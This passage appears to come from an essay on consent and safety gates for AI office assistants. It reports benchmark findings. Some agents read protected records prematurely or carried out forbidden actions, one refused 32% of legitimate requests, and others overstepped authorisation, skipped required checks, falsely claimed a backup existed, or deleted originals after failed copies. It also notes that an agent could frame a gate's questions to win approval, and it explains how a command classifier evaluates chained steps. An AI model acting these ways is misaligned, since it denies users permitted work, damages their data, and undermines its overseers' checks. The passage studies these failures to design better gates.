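The best two of 11 models each passed just under 60% of the 100 tasks, but they had opposite weaknesses. Google's Gemini 4 Neon never carried out a forbidden payment, export or other such action, but it opened protected records too early in 34% of the forbidden cases. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rarely opened records too early, but it refused 32% of legitimate requests. On the 42 tasks that restrict reading, Neon passed 10% and Astra 72%. On the other 58 tasks, Neon passed 95% and Astra 51%.

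Across all models, 78.3% of violations in the forbidden cases were premature reads, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already gathered enough evidence. The first figure partly reflects how many tasks restrict reading. Even so, a gate that checks only payments and deletions would miss most of these violations.

Like the agent, the gate may need consent for its own actions, including gathering evidence. Searching Ana's mailbox might help it estimate whether she agreed to a deletion, but she may not have agreed to the search. If she hasn't, the gate has to decide without that evidence.

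Agents did much better when told what to check. On 12 further tasks that restrict reading, Zhao and Lin added about sixty words naming the policy and the conditions to confirm, without saying whether the conditions held. The success rates of four models, which had ranged from 31% to 86%, rose to between 97% and 100%. The set is small, and only one model's improvement over the full suite of 24 tasks remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the result agrees with Yang's. The models could apply a rule once they had it, and they failed because they didn't know, or didn't look for, the rule that applied.

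An action can also be wrong for reasons other than a lack of consent. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of agents that are not under attack into five classes of constraint. These classes apply to the office assistant as follows.

| Constraint | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent goes beyond what the user authorised | Asked for a list of old files, it deletes them |
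| Procedural | The action is authorised, but the agent skips a required check | It deletes the right folder without the confirmation that company rules demand |
| Factual | The agent relies on a claim it has no evidence for | It says a backup exists without having looked |
| Capability | The agent relies on a tool or permission it doesn't have | It tries to edit a file with read-only access |
| State | The agent loses track of what has happened | The copy to the archive fails, and it deletes the original anyway |

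Only the first class is strictly a lack of authorisation. In the last example, Ana may have agreed to every step, and a gate that predicted her consent perfectly would still let the assistant destroy her file.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models could spot all five kinds. With the complete record of a run, the best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.80. A gate never has the complete record, so they also cut the unsafe runs off just after the first risky action. The best score was then 0.64, from GPT-5.5, whose published accuracy and F1 imply that it missed about 55% of the unsafe runs and flagged 13% of the safe ones. Finding the risky step and naming the exact type of failure was harder still. The best model scored 0.38, even with credit for answers within three steps of the right one, while trained people scored 0.73.

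### Consent to each step and consent to the total

Ana might refuse "delete the budget" as a separate request but accept it as the last step in moving her files to a new drive. She might also approve twenty deletions one by one, then object that the assistant has deleted every draft of her report. A gate based on whether she would agree to the next step can therefore give a different result from one based on whether she would agree to everything done so far, and either can be stricter.

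Amornbunchornvej (2026), in *Collective Counterfactual Planning*, proves a result of this kind in a geometric model of human teams. Each move in a plan is an arrow in a space with several dimensions, and each person can see only some of them. How well a person understands an arrow v is

I(v) = (length of the part of v they can see)² / (length of v)²,

and they take part only if I(v) is at least some threshold τ. Under stepwise consent, v is the next move. Under cumulative consent, v is the total displacement since the start, including that move.

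Suppose a person sees only the horizontal direction and has a threshold of 0.8. The plan is to move 1 unit right and then 0.3 units up. The person can't see the upward move, so I = 0 for that step and stepwise consent fails. The total displacement is (1, 0.3), for which I = 1/1.09, or about 0.92, so cumulative consent succeeds.

The opposite happens to a person who sees only the vertical direction, also with a threshold of 0.8. A teammate has moved right and slightly up, to (1, 0.36), and this person must move 0.36 units straight down. Under the stepwise rule they agree, because they understand the move completely (I = 1). Under the cumulative rule they refuse, because the total would become (1, 0), which is entirely horizontal, so I = 0. Amornbunchornvej proves that no other plan available to this team reaches the goal under the cumulative rule, just as no plan in the first example does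 under the stepwise rule. So neither rule permits everything the other does.

The model treats consent as a matter of understanding, but Ana may understand a deletion perfectly and still refuse. It doesn't settle which rule a gate should use for her files. The model also shows that if the rule may change from step to step, some plans pass that would fail if either rule were used throughout. An agent that could choose how the gate framed each question could therefore get more plans approved. Requiring both kinds of consent at every step would prevent this, but it would also block the move to the new drive.

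Auto mode evaluates chained commands as a single action and separate commands one at a time, with the earlier ones as context. If the assistant uses one chained command to copy Ana's budget to the new drive and delete the original, the classifier evaluates both steps together. If the assistant sends the deletion separately, the classifier has to infer from the earlier commands that a copy exists, and its input doesn't show whether the copying succeeded.
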